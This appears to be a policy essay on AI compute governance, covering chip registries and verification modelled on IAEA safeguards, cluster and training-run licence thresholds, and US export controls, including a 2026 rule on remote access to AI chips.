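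That suggests hardware might be a relatively easy subject for a first agreement. Scher and Thiergart are less optimistic about the politics, because checking the list requires access to other countries' data centres. They recommend some of both, but favour following chips through the supply chain over searching for secret buildings. None of this requires a registry of individual chips. Baker and colleagues say organisations could declare whole clusters instead, but records of each chip would make the declarations easier to verify.

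### What nuclear inspectors missed in Iraq

Baker and colleagues adapted their scheme from one that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that countries without nuclear weapons are not diverting nuclear material to build them. These countries sign safeguards agreements that require them to declare all their nuclear material. In practice, inspectors concentrated for about 20 years on material and facilities that governments had declared. Inspectors discovered Iraq's secret nuclear programme in 1991, after the Gulf War.

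Iraq did some of its secret work inside facilities that inspectors already monitored. According to the Australian delegate's statement in IAEA conference records from 1991, Iraq had produced and separated plutonium there without declaring it. The AI equivalent is secret training on a known cluster. Iraq did other work in unmonitored parts of a known site. Before the war, inspectors at Tuwaitha had visited two reactors, a small store and a small fabrication plant. An account published by the Washington Institute says that Iraq did most of its clandestine development in another area of the site, where no safeguards inspector had ever been. A company could similarly hide a cluster in an unvisited hall of a declared data centre.

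The inspectors' routine work gave them little idea of where to look. According to an IAEA account of the first inspections, the press had speculated for years, but the little additional information available came from national sources, which edited it before passing it on.

The IAEA concluded that its safeguards had worked well for declared material but had left it poorly equipped to detect undeclared material. Over the next two years, its governing board adopted terms that required inspectors to verify that states' declarations were complete as well as correct. This required no new treaty, because the existing agreements already covered all nuclear material and their drafters had rejected a proposal to limit inspections to what states reported. The agency began to assess each country as a whole instead of one facility at a time. In 1997 it added a model for further agreements, called Additional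 Protocols, which give inspectors access to more information and places. By March 2023 they were in force with 141 states.

Checking what a state has declared can also help expose what it has left out. In 1992 and 1993, inspectors found that North Korea's declaration didn't match their own findings, and asked to see two more sites. North Korea refused, and the board referred the matter to the UN Security Council. The agency had not proved what was at the sites, but it had good reason to doubt that the declaration was complete. The four checks on AI hardware would probably support one another in the same way, more than the weakest-check rule implies. For instance, if a company declared fewer chips than its known purchases suggest, inspectors would have reason to doubt its declaration.

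The comparison is limited because Iraq broke an existing promise to declare everything, while neither the EU's AI Act nor SB 53 requires developers to declare all their chips. AI inspectors would first need a declaration that they could check for completeness. AI chips also have many ordinary commercial uses, so finding an unlisted cluster would be less alarming than finding an unlisted plutonium plant.

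### The senators' three stages

In April 2024, US Senators Mitt Romney (Republican), Jack Reed (Democrat), Jerry Moran (Republican) and Angus King (independent) proposed a system that would have started with hardware, in a letter to the leaders of the Senate's AI working group. The proposal created no legal duties. Reed's office announced it in *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, which quotes Romney's hope that it would be a "starting point for discussion".

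The full text, archived in AGORA's *Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024), is about biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear threats. It covers future models trained with more than 10^26 operations, provided that they are general-purpose or intended for work in one of those fields. Oversight would take place at three stages:

- **Hardware.** Companies that sell or rent large amounts of computing hardware for AI development would report large purchases and large-scale use. They would also have to know and vet their customers, especially foreign ones.
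- **Development.** Developers would notify the overseer before starting to train a frontier model. They would build in safeguards against the four threats and protect the model from theft.
- **Deployment.** Developers would need an evaluation and a licence before release. A low-risk model might get a licence for open-source release, and a riskier one only for vetted customers or limited public use.

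The senators left open whether the overseer should be a new agency, a coordinating body or an existing department such as Commerce or Energy. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group concerned with catastrophic risks from AI, welcomed the proposal but wanted a wider scope. MIRI's *Response to Romney, Reed, Moran, King Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024) argues that hard-to-control autonomous systems could cause a catastrophe even when their users mean well. Covering that risk would change what the overseer tests for before release, but the hardware reports could stay the same.

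Those reports are useful because they come from someone other than the developer. If a seller reports that a firm has bought 100,000 H100s, and the firm has not announced a training run, officials have a reason to ask what the chips are for. Under SB 53 they would not have that reason to ask. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, had made a similar proposal the year before (CNAS 2023). It proposed tracking data centres that could efficiently produce frontier models, setting minimum cybersecurity standards for them, and requiring "Know Your Customer" checks on anyone using large amounts of computing power.

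Customer checks matter most for cloud providers, because even an accurate registry lists only the chips' owner, not the customer who rents them. The provider knows who pays, how many chips they use and for how long. It can use this to calculate an upper limit on how much training the customer could have done, without looking at the customer's code.

A customer could get around this by renting 2,000 chips from each of five providers. No provider would see a cluster of 10,000, although coordinating a training run across all five would be harder. An overseer that received all five reports could add up the chips, but only if it could tell that the five differently named customers were the same company.

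The senators suggested that reporting might begin at "the level specified by" Executive Order 14110. If they meant its threshold for clusters, that would be about 101,000 H100s at 16 bits. The 10,000-chip cluster is a tenth of that size, so no seller would have to report it, although it could train a model above the senators' own 10^26 FLOP threshold in 290 days. A better trigger would combine the number of chips with how long a customer uses them. On the assumptions used here, 10^26 FLOP takes about 97,500 H100-months, which could be 97,500 chips for one month or 9,750 for ten. Chip-months are fairly easy to measure when chips are rented. When a company buys its chips, the seller doesn't know how long they will run, so the threshold for purchases would have to be lower.

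Cloud providers have a commercial reason not to question good customers too closely. Baker and colleagues suggest that international agreements could treat a failure to report a violation as a sign of complicity, because a provider or its government would normally notice a violation on its own computers before foreign inspectors did. Ignoring violations would then be risky for the provider. None of this would catch a developer who bought chips from smugglers.

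### Is hardware knowledge really a precondition?

Regulators don't need to know where the hardware is to enforce rules on well-known companies that cooperate. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral have all signed the EU's voluntary code of practice, Arab 48 reports. Regulators can question these companies, examine their released models and fine them without a chip registry. People they harm can also sue them, and for anything short of a catastrophe, liability works reasonably well when the defendant can be identified and can pay damages.

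The evidence an inspector needs depends on what the authority wants to establish. Showing that a particular released model passed a particular test requires only that model and a reliable test, but showing that nobody has trained an untested model above 10^26 FLOP requires knowing about every place where someone could have done so. Baker and colleagues note that verifiers can skip or simplify some of the four checks if they only want to confirm narrower claims. Their weakest-check rule also assumes that a violator chooses a route deliberately. A company that was merely careless wouldn't hide a data centre, so its mistakes would fall in the other three categories. If they were spread evenly over those categories, the invented figures above would give an average detection rate of 80%, and improving any of the three checks would help.

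Whistleblowers can sometimes reveal a hidden cluster when no registry exists. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes relatively simple and ready to use, and they think such programmes could contribute to all four checks. The difficulty is that success depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. If 100 people know about the cluster and each has an independent 1% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is

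1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%

With 20 people it falls to 18%. The assumption of independence is generous, because fear of punishment affects everyone at once and an employer can select for loyalty.

SB 53 protects whistleblowers at frontier developers only if their job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Developers may not retaliate against these employees for warning the authorities about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, and the largest developers must give them an anonymous internal channel for reports. A technician who installs servers in an unlisted building would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

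At the deployment stage, "precondition" is wrong for another reason. A criminal group with a stolen model can run it on 25 H100s, far too few for a system designed to find clusters of thousands to notice. Baker and colleagues leave small-scale use out of their scope, partly to limit government intrusion, and they admit that a frontier model may be dangerous without being deployed at scale. Knowing where the large clusters are would not prevent small-scale use of a stolen model, but better protection of the weights might. Scher and Thiergart suggest using strong security to keep a model inside one data centre, which inspectors could monitor closely.

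The argument is much stronger for agreements between rivals such as the United States and China. Each would limit its own AI development because it believed the other was doing the same, and would lose if it was wrong. An American regulator can take a domestic developer to court, but it can't expect Chinese courts or employees to expose a secret project that the Chinese government wants to protect, and China would have the same doubts about the United States. Even if inspectors could confirm that every declared model followed the rules, a cautious government might refuse to sign without some assurance that the other side had no hidden clusters. Both governments would still need a way to find out what the known clusters compute.

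Scher and Thiergart describe a situation in which no such agreement would be needed, at least in the short term. If strict export controls preserved the American lead and very strong cybersecurity prevented model theft, the US government could control frontier development through domestic law. It would not need inspections in China, but it would still have to make sure that US chips did not end up there.

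Any of these arrangements would become easier to evade over time. Baker and colleagues expect that better chips and more efficient algorithms will eventually put any fixed level of AI capability within reach of violators. If algorithms became twice as efficient, a developer could get the same result from 5,000 hidden H100s as from the 10,000 in the example, and the smaller number would be harder for inspectors to find. Baker and colleagues therefore see verification mainly as a way to understand the newest systems and prepare defences before others can build them.

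## Which chips and clusters should need a licence?

A licensing law needs a compute threshold, which legislators can set for a single chip, a cluster or a training run. Their choice determines who has to apply and when, and how easily a developer could get the same computing power without applying.

### Chip, cluster or training run

A chip threshold is the easiest to enforce, because the manufacturer knows how fast each model is before selling the first one, and a customs officer can check a model number. Export law mostly starts from single chips for this reason. But a buyer can make up for slower chips by buying more of them. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so 3.3 chips just under a threshold of 4,800 would match it, and 33,000 would match 10,000 H100s. The slower chips would cost more to connect and power, but none of them would need a licence. A hospital would have to apply for a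 licence even to buy a single H100 to analyse scans.

A cluster threshold adds the chips together, so it treats the 33,000 slow chips like the 10,000 fast ones and exempts the hospital. But someone has to decide which chips count. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) drafts a treaty to stop anyone from building AI far more capable than humans. Its cluster threshold of 16 H100-equivalents is the lowest discussed here. According to MIRI's *Summary* of the treaty, an H100 has 3–10 times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware. A gaming café with 100 PCs, each a fifth as powerful as an H100, would have 20 H100-equivalents and exceed the threshold if its chips counted. Scher and Thiergart expect regulators to classify some chips as AI chips and ignore the rest, so a cluster threshold also needs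 a rule about single chips.

A licensing rule for clusters also needs a definition of "linked". Executive Order 14110 counted machines as a cluster only if they were in one data centre and had network connections faster than 100 gigabits per second. The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues counts chips as linked if they meet any one of three tests: they are in the same place, the connections between them exceed 25 gigabits per second, or they are networked to work together. Suppose three university departments each keep eight H100s in the same basement and have never connected them. The executive order would treat these as three small groups of chips, while the treaty would treat them as a cluster of 24. The wider definition makes sense if the worry is that someone could join the chips with a few cables overnight. Its third test is harder to apply, because an inspector would have to find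 out whether chips in different places are working on the same job.

A training-run threshold counts only the operations used to train a model, regardless of who owns the chips or how they are arranged. It therefore covers training on rented chips and exempts a company that uses a large cluster for something else. Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues add in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* that developers can estimate the number of operations before training and regulators can verify it afterwards. They recommend using the threshold as a filter that triggers closer scrutiny, because training compute doesn't track every risk and is an imprecise measure of how harmful a model may be.

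Even this count depends on what it includes. In the *Appendixes* to *Keep the Future Human*, a 2025 essay for the Future of Life Institute, Anthony Aguirre proposes including the computing used to prepare data and to train any larger model that supplied training material. Suppose a developer trains a large model with 9 × 10^25 FLOP and uses its answers to train a smaller one with 2 × 10^25. The smaller model's own training is far below a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, but Aguirre's method brings its total to at least 1.1 × 10^26, which is above the threshold. He leaves out discarded trial models, although they also use computing power.

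A chip threshold works best at the sale, a cluster threshold when the owner assembles the hardware, and a training threshold when the owner decides how to use it. Scher and colleagues would regulate all three stages by tracking AI chips from production, keeping clusters above 16 H100-equivalents in monitored facilities, requiring approval for training above 10^22 FLOP and prohibiting it above 10^24 FLOP.

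### How far apart the proposals are

The table converts five proposals into H100s and into the training compute they could supply in a year. It uses the formula from the first section, with 16-bit operations, 40% of peak speed and 31.5 million seconds:

FLOP per year = H100s × (989 × 10^12) × 0.4 × 31,536,000

| Proposal | What the threshold applies to | H100s | FLOP per year | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
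| Executive Order 14110 | Cluster of 10^20 operations per second | 101,000 | 1.3 × 10^27 | Report to the US government |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | Cluster of 10^20 FLOP/s, cited as an example | 101,000 | 1.3 × 10^27 | Closer scrutiny |
| Keep the Future Human | Linked cluster of 10^18 FLOP/s | 1,010 | 1.3 × 10^25 | Regular remote permission to keep computing |
| Scher and colleagues | Cluster above 16 H100-equivalents | 16 | 2.0 × 10^23 | Monitored facilities only |
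| Belfield | Each state-of-the-art chip | 1 | 1.2 × 10^22 | Entry in a registry |

Only the first of these was ever official policy, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The figure in the second row comes from *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025), which mentions 10^20 FLOP/s and a training ceiling of 10^25 FLOP as numbers that regulatory proposals often use, but leaves the choice to a panel of experts. The last row comes from *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024), which proposes giving each advanced chip a unique ID and later adding random audits. Belfield's stricter requirements depend on the size of the training run, and he takes 10^26 FLOP as the emerging standard for that threshold.

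The highest cluster threshold is about 6,300 times the lowest, mostly because the thresholds have different purposes. A cluster at the executive order's threshold could perform a 10^26 FLOP training run in a month, so the government would have learned about the facilities best suited to frontier training. Aguirre's threshold covers a cluster that would take about 290 days to reach 10^25 FLOP. The treaty's threshold suits the much smaller training runs that the treaty covers. Sixteen H100s would reach its limit of 10^24 FLOP in five years and its monitoring threshold of 10^22 in 18 days, but would need 500 years to reach 10^26. Scher and colleagues also care about the total number of chips outside monitoring, since many small clusters can add up.

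The number of chips needed to reach a FLOP/s threshold can depend heavily on bit length, which Aguirre doesn't state. In Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI*, he equates 10^18 FLOP/s with roughly 1,000 H100s or only 100 B200s. At 16 bits, a B200 is a little over twice as fast as an H100, so the threshold would be about 440 B200s. The figure of 100 makes sense only if the B200s work with much shorter numbers. A law could avoid this problem by setting the threshold at a combined TPP of 16 million, equivalent to about 1,010 H100s or 440 B200s.

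### Counting memory as well as speed

In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, a MIRI analysis, Rahman (2026) found that cluster thresholds based on speed alone are not enough to stop a determined developer from exceeding limits on training. The finding comes from a simulation that extrapolates from much smaller experiments. Rahman considers the exact figures uncertain at the largest scales but the general result robust.

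His first remedy is a second threshold for high-bandwidth memory. He would require registration of any cluster that exceeds 16 H100s in either speed or memory. Sixteen H100s have

16 × 80 = 1,280 gigabytes

of memory. The H200 is about as fast as the H100 but has 141 gigabytes. A threshold based only on speed would let someone own 16 H200s without registering them, whereas the memory threshold would allow only nine, which have 1,269 gigabytes. Rahman recommends adding this limit to the treaty by Scher and colleagues, which sets its cluster threshold by computing speed alone.

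Al Ramiah and colleagues prefer to use memory speed and connection speed only for secondary checks, because these measures are too complex and variable to trigger a rule clearly. This is less of a problem for Rahman's proposal, which counts memory capacity, a fixed number on a chip's datasheet. He estimates that ordinary research workstations with four to eight chips would stay well below the limit.

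Rahman doesn't think a memory threshold would be enough either. He also recommends a chip registry with location verification, programmes that protect and reward whistleblowers, and inspections at short notice. He rates the registry as highly effective against companies and other private groups but only moderately effective against governments. These measures support one another because anyone trying to stay below both thresholds would need more sites and more staff, which would give inspectors more to find and create more potential whistleblowers.

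### What a cluster licence could require

The executive order asked only for a report. A licence could set conditions on who holds the chips and what happens to them afterwards, and the proposals contain most of the parts of such a licence.

The applicant would have to prove its identity, including who ultimately owns the company, because otherwise one buyer could use several companies to stay below the threshold. It would also have to name the building where the chips will be, ask for permission before moving them, and state their purpose. Belfield suggests that developers could submit a structured argument that a planned frontier training run is acceptably safe, including the capabilities they expect and their plans for testing. Regulators might eventually have to approve each such run in advance, as they do for rocket launches.

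Security conditions would protect the model from theft. Belfield refers to five security levels defined by RAND. The third should probably stop criminal groups and disloyal employees, but he reported in 2024 that no company had reached it. Requiring level three for a licence at the time would have shut down the whole industry, so an authority would probably have to start with a lower level and give companies a deadline to improve.

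During the licence period, the owner would file anonymised reports on how much the chips were used, and inspectors would check these against what they found on site. The licence would then expire unless the authority renewed it. Al Ramiah and colleagues would let the authority refuse renewal if, for example, a chip had moved to a prohibited country or had links to a prohibited user. They would build the expiry into the chips, which would stop or slow down after a set number of operations until they received a new licence. In Aguirre's similar but more continuous version, a remote "governor" would receive data on the cluster's activity and regularly decide whether the cluster may keep running.

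### One application from start to finish

Suppose a country requires a licence for clusters that can perform more than 10^18 16-bit operations per second, or about 1,010 H100s. A drug company wants to buy 2,000 H100s for $50 million and use them to design proteins. (The company, the licensing agency and the details of its rules are invented.)

The company sends the agency the names of its owners and the address of its data centre. The agency looks up the address in the chip registry and finds that the parent company already has 400 H100s in the same building. It decides to treat all 2,400 chips as one cluster.

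The company says that its largest training run will take 5 × 10^24 FLOP, which would occupy the new chips for 73 days. The agency compares this with what the whole cluster could do in a year:

2,400 × (989 × 10^12) × 0.4 × 31,536,000 ≈ 3.0 × 10^25 FLOP

That is six times the size of the declared run. The company will also need the chips for experiments and for running its finished models, so the difference isn't suspicious. But the cluster could perform a 10^25 FLOP training run in about four months, so the agency grants a one-year licence on the condition that the company gives notice before any run of that size. It also requires better protection for the data centre, because someone might misuse a model that designs proteins.

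The seller now ships the chips and sends their serial numbers to the agency. An inspector visits after the delivery and finds 1,984 chips in servers and 16 spares in a locked room. All the numbers match. Over the next six months, the company's usage reports look normal.

Then a second inspector finds only 1,960 of the new chips. The company says it returned 40 faulty ones, but the supplier has a record of only ten. The missing 30 would supply less than 4 × 10^23 FLOP a year, so they matter little for frontier training, but they are enough to run one copy of a stolen trillion-weight model. The agency fines the company and blocks further purchases until someone accounts for the chips.

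At the end of the year, the company applies for renewal and asks to rent its spare capacity to others. The agency agrees, provided the company checks its customers' identities. If the agency had refused to renew the licence, ordinary H100s would have kept working, and the agency would have needed the company's cooperation or a court order to have them switched off.

The delay may cost the company more than the paperwork does. If it has already paid for the chips and expects to use them for five years, each month of waiting wastes about $830,000 of their value. A legal deadline for the agency's decision would therefore help applicants a lot, but the agency would need enough staff to meet it.

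### High or low?

A lower threshold covers more of the world's hardware but also many more harmless owners. The next table compares the three cluster thresholds. The second column gives an upper limit on the number of licensees, calculated by dividing the 15 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI counted in world sales by the cluster size. The true number would be much lower because a few companies own a large share of the chips. The other columns assume that an H100 costs $25,000 and that getting a licence costs $200,000, which is an invented figure.

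| Threshold | Maximum number of clusters | Cost of chips at the threshold | Licence cost as a share of chip cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 101,000 H100s | 150 | $2.5 billion | 0.008% |
| 1,010 H100s | 15,000 | $25 million | 0.8% |
| 16 H100s | 940,000 | $400,000 | 50% |

Pistillo and colleagues argue that training thresholds let regulators focus on potentially dangerous systems without burdening small companies, universities or individual researchers. Belfield expects that only a few companies will be able to perform frontier training runs, once or twice a year each, and that compliance will be a small part of their costs. These arguments are convincing for thresholds near the frontier, but not for a threshold of 16 H100s, at which a full licence could cost half as much as the chips.

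According to MIRI, the treaty's threshold would exclude most household and personal use, but it would cover a university with 24 H100s in its basement, and those chips would have to move to a monitored facility. If Anyone Builds It's *Chip Consolidation*, a commentary on the draft treaty, suggests that each country could organise this itself for smaller data centres, overseen by an international body. The researchers might still be able to use the chips remotely, but they would lose control of their equipment, and scientists whose work has nothing to do with frontier AI would bear part of the burden of preventing it. Scher and colleagues think the chance of extinction is high enough to justify heavy burdens, but someone who thinks it is negligible will disagree, however cheap the licence becomes.

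A high threshold can also protect the companies that are already ahead. They may have built their clusters before the law took effect, and they have lawyers and former officials to deal with the agency. A challenger needs its licence while it is trying to catch up. If the largest training runs double in size every six months, a six-month delay will halve the size of the challenger's planned run relative to the largest runs. The leading companies also have much of the expertise that the agency needs, so they will probably influence its standards strongly. They could sincerely recommend expensive precautions that also benefit them.

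A government could also abuse the agency's powers. Under Belfield's scheme, companies that don't comply could lose the right to accumulate large numbers of advanced chips. This threat would be a strong way to enforce safety rules, but a corrupt government could use it to punish a company that supports the opposition. Scher and colleagues admit that centralised hardware, monitored training and tracking of researchers could help an authoritarian government. They argue that having no agreement would be worse, because as few as one to ten people might end up in control of a superintelligence. To limit abuse, they suggest narrow legal powers, transparency and control by several countries.

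Their comparison works only if superintelligence is a realistic prospect. For someone who expects AI to develop slowly, the alternative to the licensing body is today's situation, in which power is spread more widely. The comparison also assumes that the agreement would succeed. If it failed, the world might get both the surveillance and the superintelligence.

Aguirre would limit the agency's information to data on how much computing takes place, with no direct access to models or their training data. He also mentions that several governors could share control, so that a chip would need signed permission from a minimum number of them. A higher minimum makes dangerous runs harder to approve but legitimate ones easier to block. With five governors, requiring all five signatures would let any one of them shut down a legitimate company, while requiring only one would let the most lenient governor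 decide what everybody may do. Requiring three is a compromise, since it takes three governors to approve a run and three to block it.

### Exemptions, tiers and revision

The simplest way to help universities and small companies is to exempt them. But exempting owners by type gives others a reason to work through a university, and exempting chips by purpose means someone has to check how they are used. An exemption based on size is easier to verify, although it creates a jump in cost at the threshold. Using the invented figures above, a company with 1,000 H100s would pay nothing, while one with 1,020 would pay $200,000.

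Tiers make the jump in requirements smaller. The training thresholds in the draft treaty work this way, with no requirements at the bottom, approval and monitoring in the middle and a ban at the top. Aguirre proposes five tiers based on how autonomous, general and intelligent a system is. They range from no requirements to a ban on models that exceed 10^27 FLOP in training or 10^20 FLOP/s in use. For clusters, a government could require a short registration form at 16 H100s, a basic licence at 1,000 and regular inspections at 100,000. If registration cost $500, the university would pay about 0.1% of the price of its chips. If owners told the truth, the government would know where small clusters were without having to approve each one. This seems better than a single threshold, but it would not satisfy Scher and colleagues, who want inspectors to be able to verify what small clusters do.

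All of these numbers will become outdated. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that experts meet regularly to revise them, using broad tests of what models can do. A new model that matched the best earlier one with less computing power would be a reason to lower the threshold. They also want regulators to be able to act quickly, as the European Commission can when it changes the AI Act's threshold without a full parliamentary vote.

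The harder question is which way the threshold should move. Belfield says that the 10^26 FLOP training threshold should rise over time, so that it continues to affect only a few frontier systems. Aguirre would allow increases if they were safe, but expects that better algorithms may require a lower limit. Hardware prices add to the disagreement. Rahman cites an estimate that AI chips deliver 1.37 times as much computing per dollar each year. At that rate, a cluster that costs $25 million today would cost

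$25 million ÷ 1.37^5 ≈ $5.2 million

in five years. A fixed threshold would therefore apply to more and more buyers. Raising it would keep the burden on small firms constant, while lowering it would make it easier to keep up with what a given amount of computing can do. A panel of experts can measure both trends, but choosing between these goals is a political decision. If the threshold does fall, the law will also have to say whether people who bought their clusters legally can keep using them while they apply.

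## What licences do governments require today?

The most important licences for AI chips today are American export licences. The United States requires them for chips going to China and some other countries. Since 19 November 2026, it has also required them for chips going to foreign data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. An American company doesn't need one to build a cluster of 100,000 H100s in Texas.

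### Four questions about a shipment

Before shipping AI chips abroad, an exporter has to answer four questions under the Export Administration Regulations, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers.

1. What is the product? Controlled products have an Export Control Classification Number. A data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more is in category 3A090.a, and a server that contains such chips is in 4A090. An H100 has more than three times the necessary TPP. An exporter who is unsure can ask for an official classification under the procedure in Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 748*.
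2. Where is it going? BIS sorts countries into groups. The most important one here is D:5, which consists of 22 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The chip rules treat Macau in the same way.
3. Who is it for? Since October 2023, the restrictions have followed companies abroad if their headquarters or ultimate parent company is in one of these countries. There is also the Entity List, a blacklist of particular companies.
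4. How will BIS review the application? For some exports there is a "presumption of denial", so the applicant should expect a refusal. For others, officials weigh each case on its merits.

Whether a distributor needs a licence to ship 100 H100s can depend on where the buyer and its parent company are based, even if every buyer would use the chips to analyse the same kind of scan. Sales to a German hospital group don't need a licence, but sales to the German subsidiary of a Chinese company do. A Singaporean hospital could in practice buy the chips freely until November 2026, but now needs a licence. The Singaporean branch of an American hospital group still doesn't.

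These rules also apply to chips that never enter the United States. TSMC makes Nvidia's chips in Taiwan, but under the "foreign direct product rule", US export law covers advanced chips made abroad with American technology. The rules still apply when such a chip is installed in a foreign-made server.

### From the 2022 controls to the H200 policy

The controls of October 2022 covered advanced chips, the computers that contain them, and the use of American products in Chinese supercomputers and chip factories. The Bureau of Industry and Security revised them a year later. It said it aimed to limit China's ability to buy advanced AI chips and to manufacture chips that are "critical for military advantage".

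In January 2025, shortly before leaving office, the Biden administration issued a much broader rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, known as the AI Diffusion Rule, would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide, with exceptions that depended on the country. Under an exception for small orders, a company could receive up to 26,900,000 TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s. The rule also restricted exports of the unpublished weights of some advanced models.

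Companies and allied governments protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. It didn't formally repeal the rule until November 2026, so for 18 months the rule remained in the regulations even though the responsible agency had told exporters to ignore it. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that this left doubts about which parts of the rule still reflected official guidance. The country tiers, the small-order exception and the control on model weights are now gone.

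In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security loosened the rules on sales to China by replacing the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The best-known chip to qualify is the H200, which has the same TPP as the H100. AMD's MI325X has a TPP of 20,919, less than half a per cent below the limit. Nvidia's B200 exceeds the limit, with a TPP of about 36,000.

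A licence under this policy caps a product's shipments to China and Macau at 50% of its shipments to customers in the United States (Federal Register, 2026). If Nvidia shipped 400,000 H200s to American customers, it could send at most 200,000 to China and Macau. A chip designed only for the Chinese market, with no American sales, would have a quota of zero. The exporter must also certify that the order won't use factory capacity that would otherwise produce similar or better chips for American customers.

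### Renting chips abroad

Chinese companies that couldn't buy the best chips could still rent them. As the controls tightened, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the world's largest importers of advanced American AI chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), and data centres in the region sold computing time to customers in China. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI computing power by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027, according to Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*.

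The US government responded with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*. As an interim final rule, it took effect on publication, on 19 November, and the public can comment until 19 January 2027. It appeared a few days after Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive. He had faced scrutiny over his ties to a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company that is suspected of diverting chips to China but denies it.

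*BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) announces that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations had never seen a BIS rule that BIS had not written. The "super intelligence" chips in the announcement are the same AI chips as before, including the H100.

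Its central provision is a new section of the regulations, § 744.24. A seller needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre that gives Chinese companies, or others with their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country, the use of more than 12,000,000 "aggregate TPP", now or in the future. (Aggregate TPP is the sum over all the chips.) In H100s, the threshold is

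12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 757.96

so the licence requirement begins with the 758th chip. National Law Review gives the equivalent as 334 B200s or 223 B300s.

That isn't many. At full load, 758 H100s draw about half a megawatt, whereas BIS guidance from May 2025 had told exporters to look closely at data centres above 10 megawatts. The new threshold is also less than half of what a single customer could have bought each year under the Diffusion Rule's small-order exception. At 40% of peak speed, the chips would need

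10^25 ÷ (758 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.4) ≈ 33 million seconds ≈ 386 days

to perform a 10^25 FLOP training run, and more than ten years for 10^26. So the threshold is low enough to stop Chinese companies from renting a frontier training cluster from one provider without a licence. But 757 rented chips could still run 30 copies of the trillion-weight model from the earlier examples.

The threshold covers only the computing power that a data centre provides to companies from the listed countries. BIS adds up this computing power across "linked data centres", which are separate sites that share resources and workloads as a unified whole, even if their only link is digital. This definition of a cluster is wider than the one in BIS's 2023 rule on supercomputers, which left out machines connected over the internet across long distances.

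A second test comes from the October 2023 rule, which restricted chip exports "for an entity" that comes from one of the listed countries. BIS now reads those words as applying whenever such a company remotely uses more than half of a data centre's total computing power. The table applies both tests to invented data centres in Norway, where the destination alone doesn't trigger a licence requirement.

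| What the data centre rents out | TPP for Chinese companies | Licence needed? |
|---|---|---|
| 700 of its 10,000 H100s to one Chinese company | 11.1 million | No |
| 400 of its 10,000 H100s to each of two Chinese companies | 12.7 million | Yes, because their access adds up |
| 600 of its 1,000 H100s to one Chinese company | 9.5 million | Yes, because the company uses more than half |
| 500 H100s at each of two linked sites to one Chinese company | 15.8 million | Yes, because the sites count together |
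| 700 H100s to a Chinese company that rents another 700 from an unconnected competitor | 11.1 million at each | Probably not |
| 4,000 of its 10,000 H100s to a Chinese online shop, only for product recommendations | 63.3 million | No, if the exporter reports it |

The fifth row shows a weakness in the rule. The threshold applies to each data centre or linked group, not to each customer, so a Chinese company could spread its demand over many small contracts. It would struggle to train one large model that way, and BIS might treat the sites as linked if the company connected them for a joint training run. But it could still run separate copies of a finished model, because they don't need fast connections between them.

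The last row reflects the exclusion for "commercial recommender systems". The data centre may provide any amount of computing power for systems that are "exclusively designed and exclusively used to rank, filter, or suggest" products or content. A system that generates new content doesn't qualify, and neither does a cluster that recommends videos but is also used to train a chatbot. These two uses may look much alike from outside the data centre, so the exclusion depends heavily on honest reports.

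### What sellers and data centres have to check

The licence requirement depends on what the seller knows, which would normally give sellers a reason to ask as few questions as possible. To deal with this, the rule counts awareness of a high probability as knowledge. If a data centre can't or won't provide enough information about its customers, the seller must also resolve the problem before shipping, or BIS will presume that the seller knew.

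A chip seller now has to find out who its customer's customers are, and who owns them. A Chinese company can't escape the rule by moving its cloud business into a nominally independent firm in Singapore, because the rule covers both direct and indirect ownership and control. It also covers work done on someone else's behalf. For example, Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that the rule applies if a customer from an unrestricted country rents the chips to train a model for a Chinese company.

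Licensing duties continue after delivery. If a data centre buys 2,000 H100s to serve European banks and two years later rents 1,000 of them to a Chinese company, BIS treats the change of use as a new transfer that needs authorisation, even though no chip has moved. The requirement applies to whoever holds the chips at that point, even if they had no part in the original sale. The seller must warn the buyer about the restriction in advance.

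Data centres that already provide "significant" computing power to companies from the listed countries have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence to continue. Otherwise they may face restrictions on future exports. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the rule doesn't define "significant", though BIS seems to mean 12,000,000 TPP, and that it doesn't identify which prohibition the licence would exempt them from.

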